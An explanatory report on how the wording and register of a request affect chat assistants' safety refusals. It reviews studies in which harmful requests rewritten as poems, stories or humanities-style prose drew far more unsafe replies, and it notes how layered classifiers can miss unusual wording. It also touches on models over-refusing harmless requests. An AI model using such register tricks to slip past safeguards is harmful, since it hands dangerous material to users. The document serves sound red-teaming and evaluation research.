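# Does the safety behaviour of chat assistants depend on how a request is worded?

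## Where refusals come from and why wording could matter

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. The company then trains the model further to follow instructions in conversation and to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building weapons. Many companies also run separate programs that can block a user's message or the model's reply.

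A person can make the same request of an assistant outright, in a poem, or through a character in a novel. A company that wants its assistant to withhold some information presumably wants it withheld in all of these cases. Researchers have been testing whether assistants behave that way since at least 2023.

### Register

Linguists call the kind of language that goes with a situation a *register*. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad describe a register by its situation, the words and grammar common in it, and how that language serves the situation. Conversation, for example, is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are dealing with each other directly. Biber and Conrad distinguish register from dialect, which goes with a group of speakers, from genre, which concerns the conventional shape of a whole text, and from style, which reflects taste. They would treat verse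 as largely a matter of genre and style, but this report uses "register" more broadly to cover plain prose, verse, legal drafting, scholarly commentary and intimate talk.

One harmless request in three registers:

- Plain prose: "How do I get a red wine stain out of a white cotton shirt?"
- Legal style: "The applicant seeks guidance as to the removal of a stain, namely red wine, from a garment, namely one white cotton shirt."
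- Verse: "My cotton shirt was white until the wine; / what takes the red out, so the white can shine?"

One good answer would serve all three. But the verse has changed the meaning slightly, since a literal reader could take its last words as a question about bleach. With harmful requests, a change like that can determine whether a model refuses. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, reworded 265 refused requests for usable material to ask for an explanation of the same topic instead. The models no longer refused in 263 cases. Jordan made this change on purpose, but a careless poetic paraphrase could make it by accident, and the tester would then wrongly attribute the model's compliance to the poetry.

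### What counts as a refusal

A *refusal* is a reply that openly declines a request. A *deflection* avoids the request without openly declining it, through a stock statement, a change of subject or a vague answer. A *partial answer* gives the user some of what they wanted. A *false refusal* is a refusal of a harmless request.

When models don't comply with a harmful request, they usually refuse explicitly. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and coded the 3,200 results. The models complied in 21% of cases (17% fully, 4% partially) and wrote a non-compliant reply in 77%. In the remaining 2%, an error message showed that a filter had intervened. Of the non-compliant replies, 90% refused explicitly and 10% only implied a refusal. Li and colleagues coded each reply by the help it gave, because models sometimes announce a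 refusal and then answer anyway.

Other researchers define refusal differently. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who turn to language models for mental health support, counts a redirection to another topic as a refusal. The judge instructions in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) do the same, and they class a partial answer as compliance if it includes harmful details. Two papers can therefore report different refusal rates for identical replies.

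### One message through a deployed assistant

Suppose a customer asks the assistant on the website of a shop that sells cleaning products, "Which of these should I never mix?" The customer is asking how to stay safe, but the question resembles a dangerous request.

Before the model receives the message, the shop's software places a *system prompt* in front of it, which contains standing instructions from the deploying company, such as to discuss only the shop's products. The system prompt blocks nothing by itself. It changes how the model replies, so its effect looks like the model's own choice, perhaps a polite reply that it can help only with orders. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks the sources of instruction in a "chain of command". Under this ranking, the model should obey the deploying company and the user except in specific categories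 that call for a refusal or a limited, safe answer.

A separate and usually smaller model, called an input *classifier*, may also screen the message. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. The user then sees either a block or a notice that a less capable model has taken over.

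If nothing has stopped the message, the model reads the system prompt and the conversation and writes a reply. A refusal at this point is ordinary prose, often with a reason. In the replies that Li and colleagues classified, 70% of the refusals cited ethics and 23% gave no reason.

An output classifier checks the reply, sometimes while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, explains that a refusal can arrive before any output or partway through, and that developers should discard the partial reply in the second case. The advantage of an output classifier over the input check is that it can judge the answer even when the question is oddly worded. This advantage is smaller if the model answers a question in verse with more verse.

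Companies also chain classifiers. In a technical report on one of its safety models, OpenAI describes using small, fast classifiers to choose which content a slower reasoning model will assess, sometimes without delaying the reply. If an unusual register keeps the fast classifiers from flagging a message, the slower, more accurate model may never assess it.

The last source of refusals is application rules, which need not depend on wording at all. In October 2025, OpenAI listed blocklists and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files) among its guardrails. Rules can also vary by account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter boundary for accounts the company rates as higher risk, and its *Safety overview* (2026) mentions age-appropriate boundaries for users under 18. Two people can therefore send the same sentence and get different replies,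 which makes it harder to compare wordings across accounts.

Customers find these interventions hard to tell apart. In the data that developers receive, Anthropic gives the same stop reason for a classifier block and for the model's own refusal, though a separate field identifies the classifier. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and acknowledges that users experience these blocks as the model refusing. Some interventions are even harder to notice. Fortune (2026) reported that AI researchers had complained that Anthropic restricted Claude Fable 5 in their field in an underhand way. Testers have a better chance of finding the source of a refusal if they can vary the parts of the system separately.

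### Cannot and will not

An *architectural constraint* is a limit that holds however a request is worded, because the system lacks the knowledge, tool or permission to fulfil it. If the shop's assistant has no connection to the payment system, it cannot issue a refund, even if the request is written as a sonnet. The *policy layer* determines whether a system that can answer a request does so, and it includes the system prompt, the classifiers and the application rules.

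Safety training belongs in the policy layer as well. Although it changes the model itself, it teaches the model when to decline and usually leaves its ability to answer intact. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI demonstrate this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two requests for the same technical details about pyrotechnics. One read like an engineering specification and the other sounded slightly more suspicious. The model answered the first in full and refused the second, so it clearly had the knowledge to answer both.

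Yuan and colleagues blame the older method of training, which taught a model to judge the intent behind the request. Their replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the reply. Each reply gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

During training, a fully unsafe reply gets no reward however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without the dangerous specifics, and a refusal that points to alternatives. In principle this should make wording matter less, because the same unsafe reply scores badly however the request is worded. In a controlled comparison, the new method improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and safety on openly malicious requests stayed about the same.

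A single product can have both policy and architectural limits. When a biology classifier stops a request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes it to Opus 5, which, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), is less capable in biology. Passing the request on is a policy decision that wording might affect, but rewording the request cannot give Opus 5 knowledge it lacks, which is an architectural limit.

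### Two explanations from 2023

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) offered two reasons why safety training fails. Their explanations remain more relevant than their success rates, which come from tests on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all long out of date.

The *mismatched generalisation* explanation is that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model can therefore understand inputs it was never trained to refuse, and it answers them as it would any others. The *competing objectives* explanation is that training rewards plausible continuation of text, obedience to instructions, and safety, and some requests put the first two in conflict with the third.

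Wei and colleagues worked mostly with encoded text and with instructions about the form of the reply, so predictions about register have to be inferred from their account. If mismatched generalisation is the cause, failures should become more common the rarer a register is in the safety training data, as long as the model still understands it. When the model no longer understands the register, its replies should be confused rather than unsafe. The form of the answer should make little difference, and adding safety examples in the neglected register should fix the problem.

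If competing objectives are the cause, a register creates conflict through the demands it brings, such as finishing the rhyme or staying in character, and not merely by being unusual. The effect should then fade when the user wants a plain prose answer. Adding safety examples in that register should help less, and a register that is already common in the safety data could still cause trouble. Real cases will often involve both causes, since a poem is rarer than prose and also invites a poem in return.

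### Counting unsafe replies

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that drew a reply judged unsafe. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, who found that verse raised it across many models, define it for a set of replies *X* as

$$\text{ASR}(X) = \frac{\text{number of replies in } X \text{ labelled unsafe}}{\text{number of replies in } X}$$

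Say a tester sends 200 harmful requests in prose, and a *judge model*, a language model that labels replies, marks 16 of the replies unsafe. The rate is 8%. The same requests in verse draw 70 unsafe replies, or 35%. The change of register has added 27 percentage points, or multiplied the rate by a little over four. (A rise from 1% to 4% is also a factor of four, so it pays to look for both figures.)

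The judge's rules can change these numbers considerably. If another 10 of the prose replies were partial answers with a few usable details, counting them as unsafe would raise the prose rate to 13%. The number of attempts also affects the rate. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, count a success if any of ten tries draws an unsafe reply. For one small Gemma model, changing the grammar of the requests raised the rate by up to 60 percentage points on that measure, but by only 24 when the model gave its single most likely reply.

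The attack success rate also leaves harmless requests out entirely. An assistant that refused everything would score a perfect 0%.

### Content or sound

Two hypotheses could explain results like these. The system may refuse based on what someone is asking for, or based on how harmful requests are usually worded. If the second is right, the system should answer some harmful requests that are worded in unfamiliar ways and refuse some harmless ones that sound alarming. If the first is right, changing a request's register without changing its meaning should cause neither error.

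Early evidence suggests that refusals depend on both the harm in a request and its wording. In one test in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a model refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words, but adding such words to harmless requests raised its refusal rate from 8% to 59%.

Klerings and colleagues found a stronger effect of form. They took 100 harmful requests phrased as commands and rewrote each in seven other grammatical forms. The attack success rate rose on all 16 models, by 15 to 71 points for the worst form. Refusals fell even though a simple probe of several models' internal states could still separate harmful from harmless requests with about 70% accuracy in every form, where guessing would give 50%. In the small Gemma model, the researchers then amplified an internal feature associated with commands. The model refused every harmful request it had previously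 answered, compared with about 18% when they amplified random features. It also began refusing about half to two-thirds of the harmless requests. Refusal in that model seems to depend on both how harmful a request is and how much it resembles a command.

A system can therefore fail by not recognising the harm, or by recognising it and not acting on it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for models that use tools, which keep much of the information about harm but refuse at a different threshold. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates cannot separate the two faults, and that they call for opposite remedies. A model that does not recognise harm needs more or better safety data, while one that recognises it but does not act needs a repair to how it uses that recognition. The results of Klerings and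 colleagues do not fit this division well, because their models seemed to recognise harm and yet more varied training data cut the worst attack success rate from 85% to 8%.

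## The same harmful requests in prose and in verse

Bisconti and colleagues published their study of verse in November 2025 and revised it in January 2026. They belong to Icaro Lab, a joint project of Sapienza University of Rome and the company DexAI. Researchers already knew that adding certain computed strings of text, called adversarial suffixes, to a request can override a model's safety training. Federico Pierucci, of the team, says in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that the group wondered whether a poem might have much the same effect without any mathematics.

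Most of the models tested gave far more unsafe replies to verse than to prose, but it is less clear that the verse itself caused the difference.

### How the study worked

The team wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian. Eight are about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, six about cyberattacks, three about manipulation, and three about loss of control, such as an AI system copying itself to other machines. The team has kept the poems private for safety reasons.

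For a larger comparison, the team used AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. It contains 1,200 harmful requests in prose, 100 in each of 12 categories such as hate, privacy, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. Half are worded as an expert might write them and half as a novice might. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, turned each request into a poem in a single step, following a fixed instruction and imitating the style of five of the hand-written poems. The team threw out the poems (under 1%) whose hazard category had changed.

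The team then sent every request, once in prose and once in verse, to 25 models from nine companies, which produced about 60,000 replies. They used no earlier conversation or system prompt and left each company's safety settings at their defaults. The results therefore show what a developer would get from the bare model with any filters the company applies by default, but not which part of the policy layer let a request through.

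Three judge models labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and the majority decided. To check the judges, five people gave 2,100 labels to 600 of the replies, and Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement. (Those 600 replies are 1% of the total, although the paper's introduction speaks of a 5% sample.)

All three judges were also among the 25 models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the poems. DeepSeek's models had the largest rise in unsafe replies. Any advantage a model has in following its own verse probably explains little of this, because unsafe replies rose less for DeepSeek-R1 than for the company's other two models.

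### Large differences between companies

On the AILuminate requests, the average attack success rate was 8.08% in prose and 43.07% in verse. The rate was higher in verse in all 12 categories. Privacy had the largest increase, from 8.07% to 52.78%, and sexual content had the smallest, from 11.90% to 36.54%.

The companies differed much more than the subjects did:

| Company | Unsafe in prose (%) | Unsafe in verse (%) | Rise (points) | Verse rate divided by prose rate |
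|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.90 | 72.04 | 62.15 | 7.3 |
| Google | 8.86 | 65.76 | 56.91 | 7.4 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 6.32 | 62.20 | 55.87 | 9.8 |
| Mistral AI | 21.89 | 70.65 | 48.76 | 3.2 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.05 | 52.20 | 46.15 | 8.6 |
| Meta | 8.32 | 46.51 | 38.19 | 5.6 |
| xAI | 11.88 | 34.99 | 23.11 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI | 1.76 | 8.71 | 6.95 | 4.9 |
| Anthropic | 2.11 | 5.24 | 3.12 | 2.5 |

OpenAI's average would be even lower without gpt-oss-20b, one of its two open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). The figure for that model rose by 19 points, while the figures for the three GPT-5 models rose by 0.7 to 5 points.

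The rate of unsafe replies rose in verse for 24 of the 25 models. The paper's title calls verse a "universal" mechanism, but for some models the rise was tiny. GPT-5 nano went from about 10 unsafe replies in 1,200 to about 18. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the exception, with its rate falling from 2.27% in prose to 0.60% in verse, or from about 27 unsafe replies to about 7.

These differences suggest that the companies' training or filtering matters a great deal. GPT-5's small rise is what one would expect if OpenAI's safe-completion training makes wording matter less. The rise is weak evidence for this, though, because the study did not compare training methods and Anthropic's models did about as well.

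The hand-written poems drew unsafe replies 62% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to all 20, while GPT-5 nano gave none. Some models that rarely gave unsafe replies to the automatic poems gave many more to the hand-written ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, went from under 10% to 45%.

With only 20 poems, a single reply changes a model's score by five points, so small gaps between models mean little. Bisconti and colleagues also write that DeepSeek's models exceeded 95%, but their table lists exactly 95% for two of them and 85% for DeepSeek-R1.

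### Where "18 times" comes from

According to the paper's abstract, verse produced attack success rates "up to 18 times higher" than prose. That figure comes from one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, whose rate rose from 2.93% in prose to 55.44% in verse.

Qwen3-Max's rate of unsafe replies rose by 52.5 percentage points in verse, only the tenth largest rise. Its multiple is so high because it gave so few unsafe replies in prose. Mistral's Magistral Medium had the highest rate in verse, 77%, but this was only 3.4 times its prose rate, which was already 23%. Ranking models by the multiple would therefore make Magistral Medium seem less affected by verse than Qwen3-Max.

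The same problem affects Bisconti and colleagues' comparison with MLCommons' tests. MLCommons rewrote its requests using known techniques for defeating safeguards, which roughly doubled the attack success rate, from 20% to 40%. Verse raised the rate about fivefold, to 43%, and the researchers infer that verse affects models more than those techniques do. But the final rates are almost the same. The increases differ mainly because the starting rates differ, partly because MLCommons used different judges. The researchers caution that the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

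Other figures have circulated. The paper's introduction uses the phrase "up to three times higher", but even the average was higher than that. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI models’ safety features can be circumvented with poetry, research finds*, reports a success rate of roughly 90% for the hand-written poems, but only some companies' models had a rate that high.

### Are smaller models safer?

Bisconti and colleagues also report that smaller models refused more often than larger ones from the same company. The clearest case is the GPT-5 family, where GPT-5 nano gave no unsafe replies to the 20 hand-written poems, GPT-5 mini gave one and GPT-5 gave two. These counts are too small to prove anything by themselves, but the three models ranked in the same order on the automatically generated poems, with unsafe reply rates of 1.5%, 3.7% and 6.1%.

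The researchers offer three possible explanations:

- Smaller models may not understand the metaphors well enough to work out what the poem is asking for.
- Larger models have probably read more literature, and whatever they learned from it may interfere with their safety training.
- Smaller models may simply refuse when an input confuses them.

It is unclear whether there is a pattern to explain. The researchers say that the Claude and Grok families show similar trends. In the Claude family, Haiku was the safest, but Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the larger Opus 4.1. In the Grok family, the trend was reversed on the hand-written poems, where the lighter Grok 4 Fast gave more unsafe replies than Grok 4 (45% against 35%). The two were almost level on the automatic ones.

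OpenAI's two open-weight models allow a clearer comparison because their names state their sizes, 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The smaller model did worse on both sets, with 65% against 50% for the larger one on the hand-written poems and 23% against 9% on the automatic ones. Google's three Gemini 2.5 models all fell between 64% and 67% on the automatic poems.

When the lab tested 40 requests written as tales instead of poems, in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), model size made no substantial difference. The earlier finding about model size seems to apply to the GPT-5 family, and perhaps Claude Haiku 4.5, more than to models in general.

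"Refused" may also be the wrong word. The judges labelled replies only as safe or unsafe, and a model can give a safe reply because it has missed the point. One of the paper's examples of a safe reply is a bland remark that the poem describes a complex process metaphorically. If smaller models misunderstand the poems, many of their replies will be like that, and each will count as a success for safety. A company would want to know whether its model refused a harmful poem or misunderstood it, since a model that misunderstood may be replaced by one that understands and answers.

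Bisconti and colleagues also give no refusal rate for harmless poems. A small model that refuses whatever confuses it should refuse some harmless verse too. Without this comparison, even Claude Haiku 4.5's excellent score is hard to interpret, because the model could have recognised the harm in the poems or been wary of poems in general.

### Was it the verse?

Bisconti and colleagues do not report how the models responded to the same 20 requests in prose, so we cannot tell how much of the 62% is due to the verse. The caption above the results also refers to the "Top 20" poems. This may be loose wording, since the rest of the paper describes only a set of 20, but if the team wrote more poems and kept the most successful ones, the 62% is inflated.

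Differences in subject could account for some or all of the gap between 62% for the hand-written poems and 43% for those DeepSeek-R1 wrote. The hand-written poems asked about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, while the automatic ones covered a different range of subjects, including defamation and sexual content. The gap therefore doesn't show that people write more effective poems than DeepSeek-R1, although Pierucci drew roughly that conclusion when he told DW that humans are apparently still better at poetry.

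The AILuminate comparison is much stronger because every request has a prose version. Its weakness is that the poems differed from the prose in several ways at once. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same lab, used the same benchmark and rewriting model and reports that the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose. That makes it hard to accept Bisconti and colleagues' claim that the rewriting changed only the surface of each request, apart from some minor drift in meaning.

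The poems also replaced much of the blunt vocabulary with metaphors. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* showed that alarming words can raise refusals even when a request is harmless, so removing them from a harmful request might lower refusals even if the request stayed in prose. Sorokoletova and colleagues came to think that the loss of explicit vocabulary partly explains why the poems were refused less often.

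According to Bisconti and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was instructed to rewrite requests in verse, preserving the original request without making it more harmful. The version of the instruction that Sorokoletova and colleagues print also tells the model to disguise the request, and it influences the kind of help that the poem requests. If the 2025 study used the same wording, it compared disguised requests in verse with undisguised requests in prose, and in some pairs the two requests were probably for different things.

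A change in what a request asks for can matter a lot, as Jordan's reworded requests showed. The check on the poems would have missed such a change because it covered only the hazard category. Suppose a prose request asks for a particular person's home address and its poetic version asks how people generally trace an address. The pair would pass because both requests are about privacy, even though a model could reasonably answer only the poem.

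The definition of an unsafe reply adds to the uncertainty. It includes instructions, technical details and substantive advice, but also "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request". An enthusiastic but vague reply to a poem could therefore count as unsafe even if it contained nothing useful. The same rule applied to the prose requests, but a poem gives a model more to engage with, such as its imagery, so the rule may have raised the rate of unsafe replies more for verse. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of refusals by coding how much help each reply gave.

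Bisconti and colleagues believe their rates are probably too low, because their judges were cautious about calling a reply unsafe. In the same passage, they cite research showing that judge models tend to call too many replies unsafe because they react to keywords, which would raise the rates. The study does not measure which effect was stronger.

The researchers also acknowledge that they used one rewriting model and one instruction, tested only English and Italian, and sent only single messages. They did not test stricter safety settings or the extra filters a company might add to a finished product. They could not say whether metre, imagery or unusual vocabulary was responsible for the effect. The lab later investigated this question in Qwen3-14B, a smaller open-weight model from Alibaba.

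So the large comparison shows that this rewriting as a whole led most of these models to give many more replies that the judges called unsafe. To attribute the increase to the verse itself, the researchers would have needed a third version of each request, written in prose but matching the poem in length, vocabulary and degree of disguise.

### Twenty pairs with a prose version

The later paper includes one small comparison between 20 poems and their prose counterparts. Sorokoletova and colleagues gave both versions to Qwen3-14B and labelled the replies by hand. The model gave 7 unsafe replies to the poems and 6 to the prose versions.

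This result may not be the missing baseline for the 20 hand-written poems of 2025. Sorokoletova and colleagues also used 20 poems on the same four subjects, but they do not say that the poems are the same, and there are some reasons for doubt. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe replies to 7 of the 20 poems (35%), while two related models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Max, gave unsafe replies to 70% and 90% of the 2025 poems. In the 2025 study, the hand-written poems also got unsafe replies more often than the automatic ones from every model except GPT-5 nano. With Qwen3-14B, the automatic poems got them more often, at 47%. None of this is conclusive, because Qwen3-14B is a different model and people, not judge models, labelled its replies.

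Qwen3-14B gave unsafe replies to 30% of these requests in plain prose, compared with about 10% of the AILuminate requests. Even if the poems are different, the 2025 requests may have been similarly effective in prose. If so, poetry would not explain a good part of the 62%.

The small difference between 7 and 6 does not prove that verse has no effect, because 7 out of 20 poems is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 18% and 57%. On the AILuminate requests, the same model's rate rose sharply, as in the earlier results, from 10.44% (125 of 1,197) to 46.92% (563 of 1,200), and this time people checked the judges' labels. The lab has therefore reproduced its main result on a model outside the original 25.

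At least two explanations could reconcile the two results. The set of 20 pairs may be too small to show a real effect. Or its pairs may match more closely in meaning than the automatic pairs do, in which case much of the large rise would come from changes in meaning and vocabulary. Sharing the pairs, at least with other researchers, would help to decide between these explanations.

### Replication and responses

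Within weeks, João Queiroz, a researcher in the arts and linguistics at the Federal University of Juiz de Fora in Brazil, published a commentary titled *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025). Despite its title, it reports no tests in Portuguese or any other language. Queiroz argues that tests in Portuguese are needed because the language has different grammar and rhythms and a large tradition of improvised and sung verse, and because models may have seen fewer safety examples in Portuguese.

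Queiroz's main criticism is that Bisconti and colleagues treat poetry as a single thing. They did not vary metre, rhyme or line breaks separately, so the effect might come from verse or merely from the novelty or complexity of the language. He suggests a comparison with experimental prose in the manner of Gertrude Stein or James Joyce, which would help because it is strange without being verse. He also objects that language models both wrote the poems and judged the replies, and that other researchers cannot see the poems to check them. His complaint that the study lacks results for individual models and risk categories no longer applies to the January 2026 version. Despite these objections, he still describes the effect as robust, while noting that nobody outside the lab had replicated it.

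In June 2026, *Voices Across Registers* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provided a partial independent test, using different requests, poems and judges from the 2025 study. Verse was one of several comparison conditions, and it drew unsafe replies in about 35% of cases across eight models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figure was 15% to 20%, compared with 67% for the automatically generated poems of 2025. This supports the view that models often answer harmful requests in verse, but it does not show how much the verse added, because the main experiment did not include the requests in plain prose.

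Google may have improved its filters in the meantime. According to eWeek's *AI's Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* (2025), Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice-president of responsibility, said the company was updating its filters to "look past the artistic nature of content". Better filters could explain Gemini's lower rate, but so could differences in the poems and requests.

The other companies said little in public. Bisconti said that his team had alerted all of them before publication and that only Anthropic had replied, saying it was reviewing the findings. eWeek reports that Meta declined to comment.

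Bertuzzi reports that the researchers also think their results show that leading companies fall short of the European Union's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice. The European Commission, which could not yet enforce the relevant rules, did not immediately comment. Bertuzzi describes DexAI as an AI safety evaluation company, so some of the researchers have a commercial interest in demand for such tests. This makes independent replication more valuable, though it is no reason to dismiss their data.

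A replication would now also need newer models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released successors to the ones in the study. Its percentages describe the assistants of late 2025. Bisconti has since made a broader claim. In The Irish Times' *Fooling AI with poetry* (2026), he calls poetry "just one example" of how a change of style can get a request past a model's safeguards. His 2025 study tested no other style, so support for that claim has to come from experiments with other kinds of writing.

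## Philosophical, theological, bureaucratic and narrative rewrites

Icaro Lab also ran two experiments on other kinds of writing, and the models gave unsafe replies more than half the time in both. But the new requests often differed from ordinary ones in task as well as register. For example, some had the model interpret or translate a text, and the different task could be what weakens a model's safety behaviour.

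### Five kinds of rewriting

The larger experiment is the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which the lab released in April 2026. Like the verse study, it starts from harmful requests in AILuminate. The lab rewrote them in five forms associated with the humanities, ranging from philosophical and theological argument to bureaucratic prose and narrative. The benchmark has 7,047 items. The lab tested 31 models, and three judge models labelled the replies.

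The original requests received unsafe replies 3.84% of the time. For the rewrites, the rate ranged from about 37% for stream of consciousness to about 65% for scholastic disputation, a medieval form of argument in which the writer poses a question, lists objections and answers them.

The lab gives two totals, 55.75% and 55.14%. The first is the average of the 31 models' rates on the rewrites, counting each model equally and excluding the original requests. The second appears to be the rate for all replies pooled together, which would be slightly lower because several models with high rates, such as Google's Gemma 4, seem to have fewer scored replies. The rates for single hazards mostly move in steps of about two percentage points, so each model probably answered roughly 700 rewrites in all, or about 45 per hazard, which is too few for small differences between hazards to mean much.

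Differences between models are much larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unsafe replies to 9% of the rewrites and Gemini 3 Flash to 81%. Anthropic's models averaged 16.73%, OpenAI's and Alibaba's Qwen models about 42%, and those of several other companies more than 65%. OpenAI's newer models, GPT-5.4 and its mini version, had rates of 30% and 23%, while its two older open-weight models had 56% and 60%.

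The verse study had also tested some of these models, and they gave unsafe replies much more often here. The rate for the larger of OpenAI's open-weight models rose from 9% on the automatic poems to 56%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had hardly ever given an unsafe reply to those poems, reached 25.5%.

The judges' instructions may have inflated the rates of unsafe replies for the rewrites. Each judge is given the reply but not the request. It is told to label a reply safe only if the reply declines, gives no actionable information, stays with general knowledge, and also offers an alternative or explains the problem. When uncertain, it must choose "unsafe". If a model responds to a theological rewrite with a harmless essay on the theology, a strict judge could label the essay unsafe because it doesn't decline anything. This would rarely happen with the original requests, because models usually refuse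 those outright.

Low rates of unsafe replies can also mislead. The models may have done best on stream of consciousness because they recognised the harm, or because they sometimes lost track of the request. In *Same Outcome, Different Evidence*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both unsafe replies and understanding on 105 harmful tasks disguised in several ways. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies 2.9% of the time both to a simple cipher and to Toki Pona, a constructed language with a tiny vocabulary. But it understood and addressed the task in 96% of the cipher cases and only 15% of the Toki Pona cases, so the 2.9% is good evidence of safe behaviour with the cipher but not with Toki Pona. Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting both rates whenever a rewrite makes a request hard to understand.

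### Stories with a request for analysis

The smaller experiment, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, came out in January 2026. The team wrote 40 short cyberpunk stories by hand, each with harmful material in its plot. They then asked the model to analyse each story using a scheme that the folklorist Vladimir Propp devised for Russian folktales. The scheme breaks tales into a fixed sequence of events, such as the hero's departure, that stay the same whoever the characters are.

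The team tested Gemini 3 Pro and the 25 models from the verse study. On average, 71.3% of replies were unsafe, and 20 of the 26 models had a rate above 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 33%, and Qwen3-Max and Llama 4 Scout had the highest, 94%.

It is not obvious which stories these figures cover. According to the captions, the rates by company, by subject and by model size come from the ten "top performing" prompts, and only the rates by model come from all 40. If that were true, the company figures would be inflated. The captions are probably wrong, for two reasons:

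- Every table has an overall rate of about 71%. The ten most successful stories should have a higher rate than the full 40, especially since the rates for different subjects range from 46% to 95%.
- The rate for Qwen's two models is 91.2%. With ten stories each, they would have produced 20 replies, and the rate would have to be a multiple of 5%. With 40 stories each, 73 unsafe replies out of 80 give the published figure.

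The second argument depends on each model having been given each story once. Each company's figure also closely matches the average of its models' rates, although Google's seems to leave out Gemini 3 Pro. So the 71.3% very likely covers all 40 stories.

The team compares this figure with the 62% for its hand-written poems and sees the difference as an escalation. Part of the gap arises because a larger share of the poems were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, where the stories succeeded only about half the time. If the stories had covered the four subjects in the same proportions as the poems, their rate would have been about 69%.

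A comparison with plain prose would be more informative. The team predicted that the stories would draw more unsafe replies than the same requests in direct or fictional prose, but reports no results for either kind of prose. It noticed that even the models that resisted rarely pointed out the harmful material, and suspects these models were being cautious in general and had not recognised what was in the story.

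The riskiest subjects also differ between the two experiments. In the stories, the rate was 95% for manipulation and 51.5% for weapons. In the benchmark, weapons had the highest rate, at about 58%, slightly above manipulation at 55%. The benchmark's manipulation group is very broad, though, and includes defamation, violent crime and health advice.

### Companies compared

The table lists the nine companies in the verse study, from lowest to highest rate on the automatic poems. The middle column gives the average rate across each company's models in the benchmark.

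| Company | Rank in verse | Unsafe, humanities rewrites (%) | Unsafe, story analysis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 17 | 48 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 42 | 50 |
| xAI | 3 | 66 | 53 |
| Meta | 4 | 63 | 91 |
| Moonshot AI | 5 | 74 | 78 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 6 | 42 | 91 |
| Google | 7 | 75 | 87 |
| Mistral AI | 8 | 73 | 85 |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 74 | 80 |

Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates on all three tests, though Qwen tied with OpenAI on the humanities rewrites. Qwen's improvement may be due to its newer models. Its four models from the 3.5 and 3.6 generations had rates between 29% and 41%, while a version of the older Qwen3-Max had a rate of 64%.

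The top two companies' advantage is much smaller in the story analysis than on the poems. GPT-5 nano gave no unsafe replies to the 20 hand-written poems but gave them to 38% of the stories. GPT-5 gave unsafe replies to two of the 20 poems and 43% of the stories. One obvious difference between the two tests is that the stories came with an assignment.

### Register and task

A request in verse may be for the same thing as the prose version, but asking for an analysis of a story changes the task. A model could fail because it doesn't detect harm in an unfamiliar register, or because it treats the request as ordinary literary analysis without checking what the finished analysis will contain.

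The lab connects this to the two explanations from 2023. It thinks poems mainly exploit mismatched generalisation, while the stories add competing objectives, because following a legitimate-looking assignment conflicts with safety. It also thinks both causes probably operate in both cases. Neither experiment can separate the two causes, because the register and the task changed together.

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts with no literary disguise. They asked the models to perform nine ordinary tasks on the texts, such as translating, summarising or explaining them. Of the responses, 51% of the translations were harmful, as were 40% of the summaries and 35% of the explanations. Averaged over all nine tasks, the rate of harmful responses was 36% for GPT-5.2, 39%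 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4% for Llama 3.

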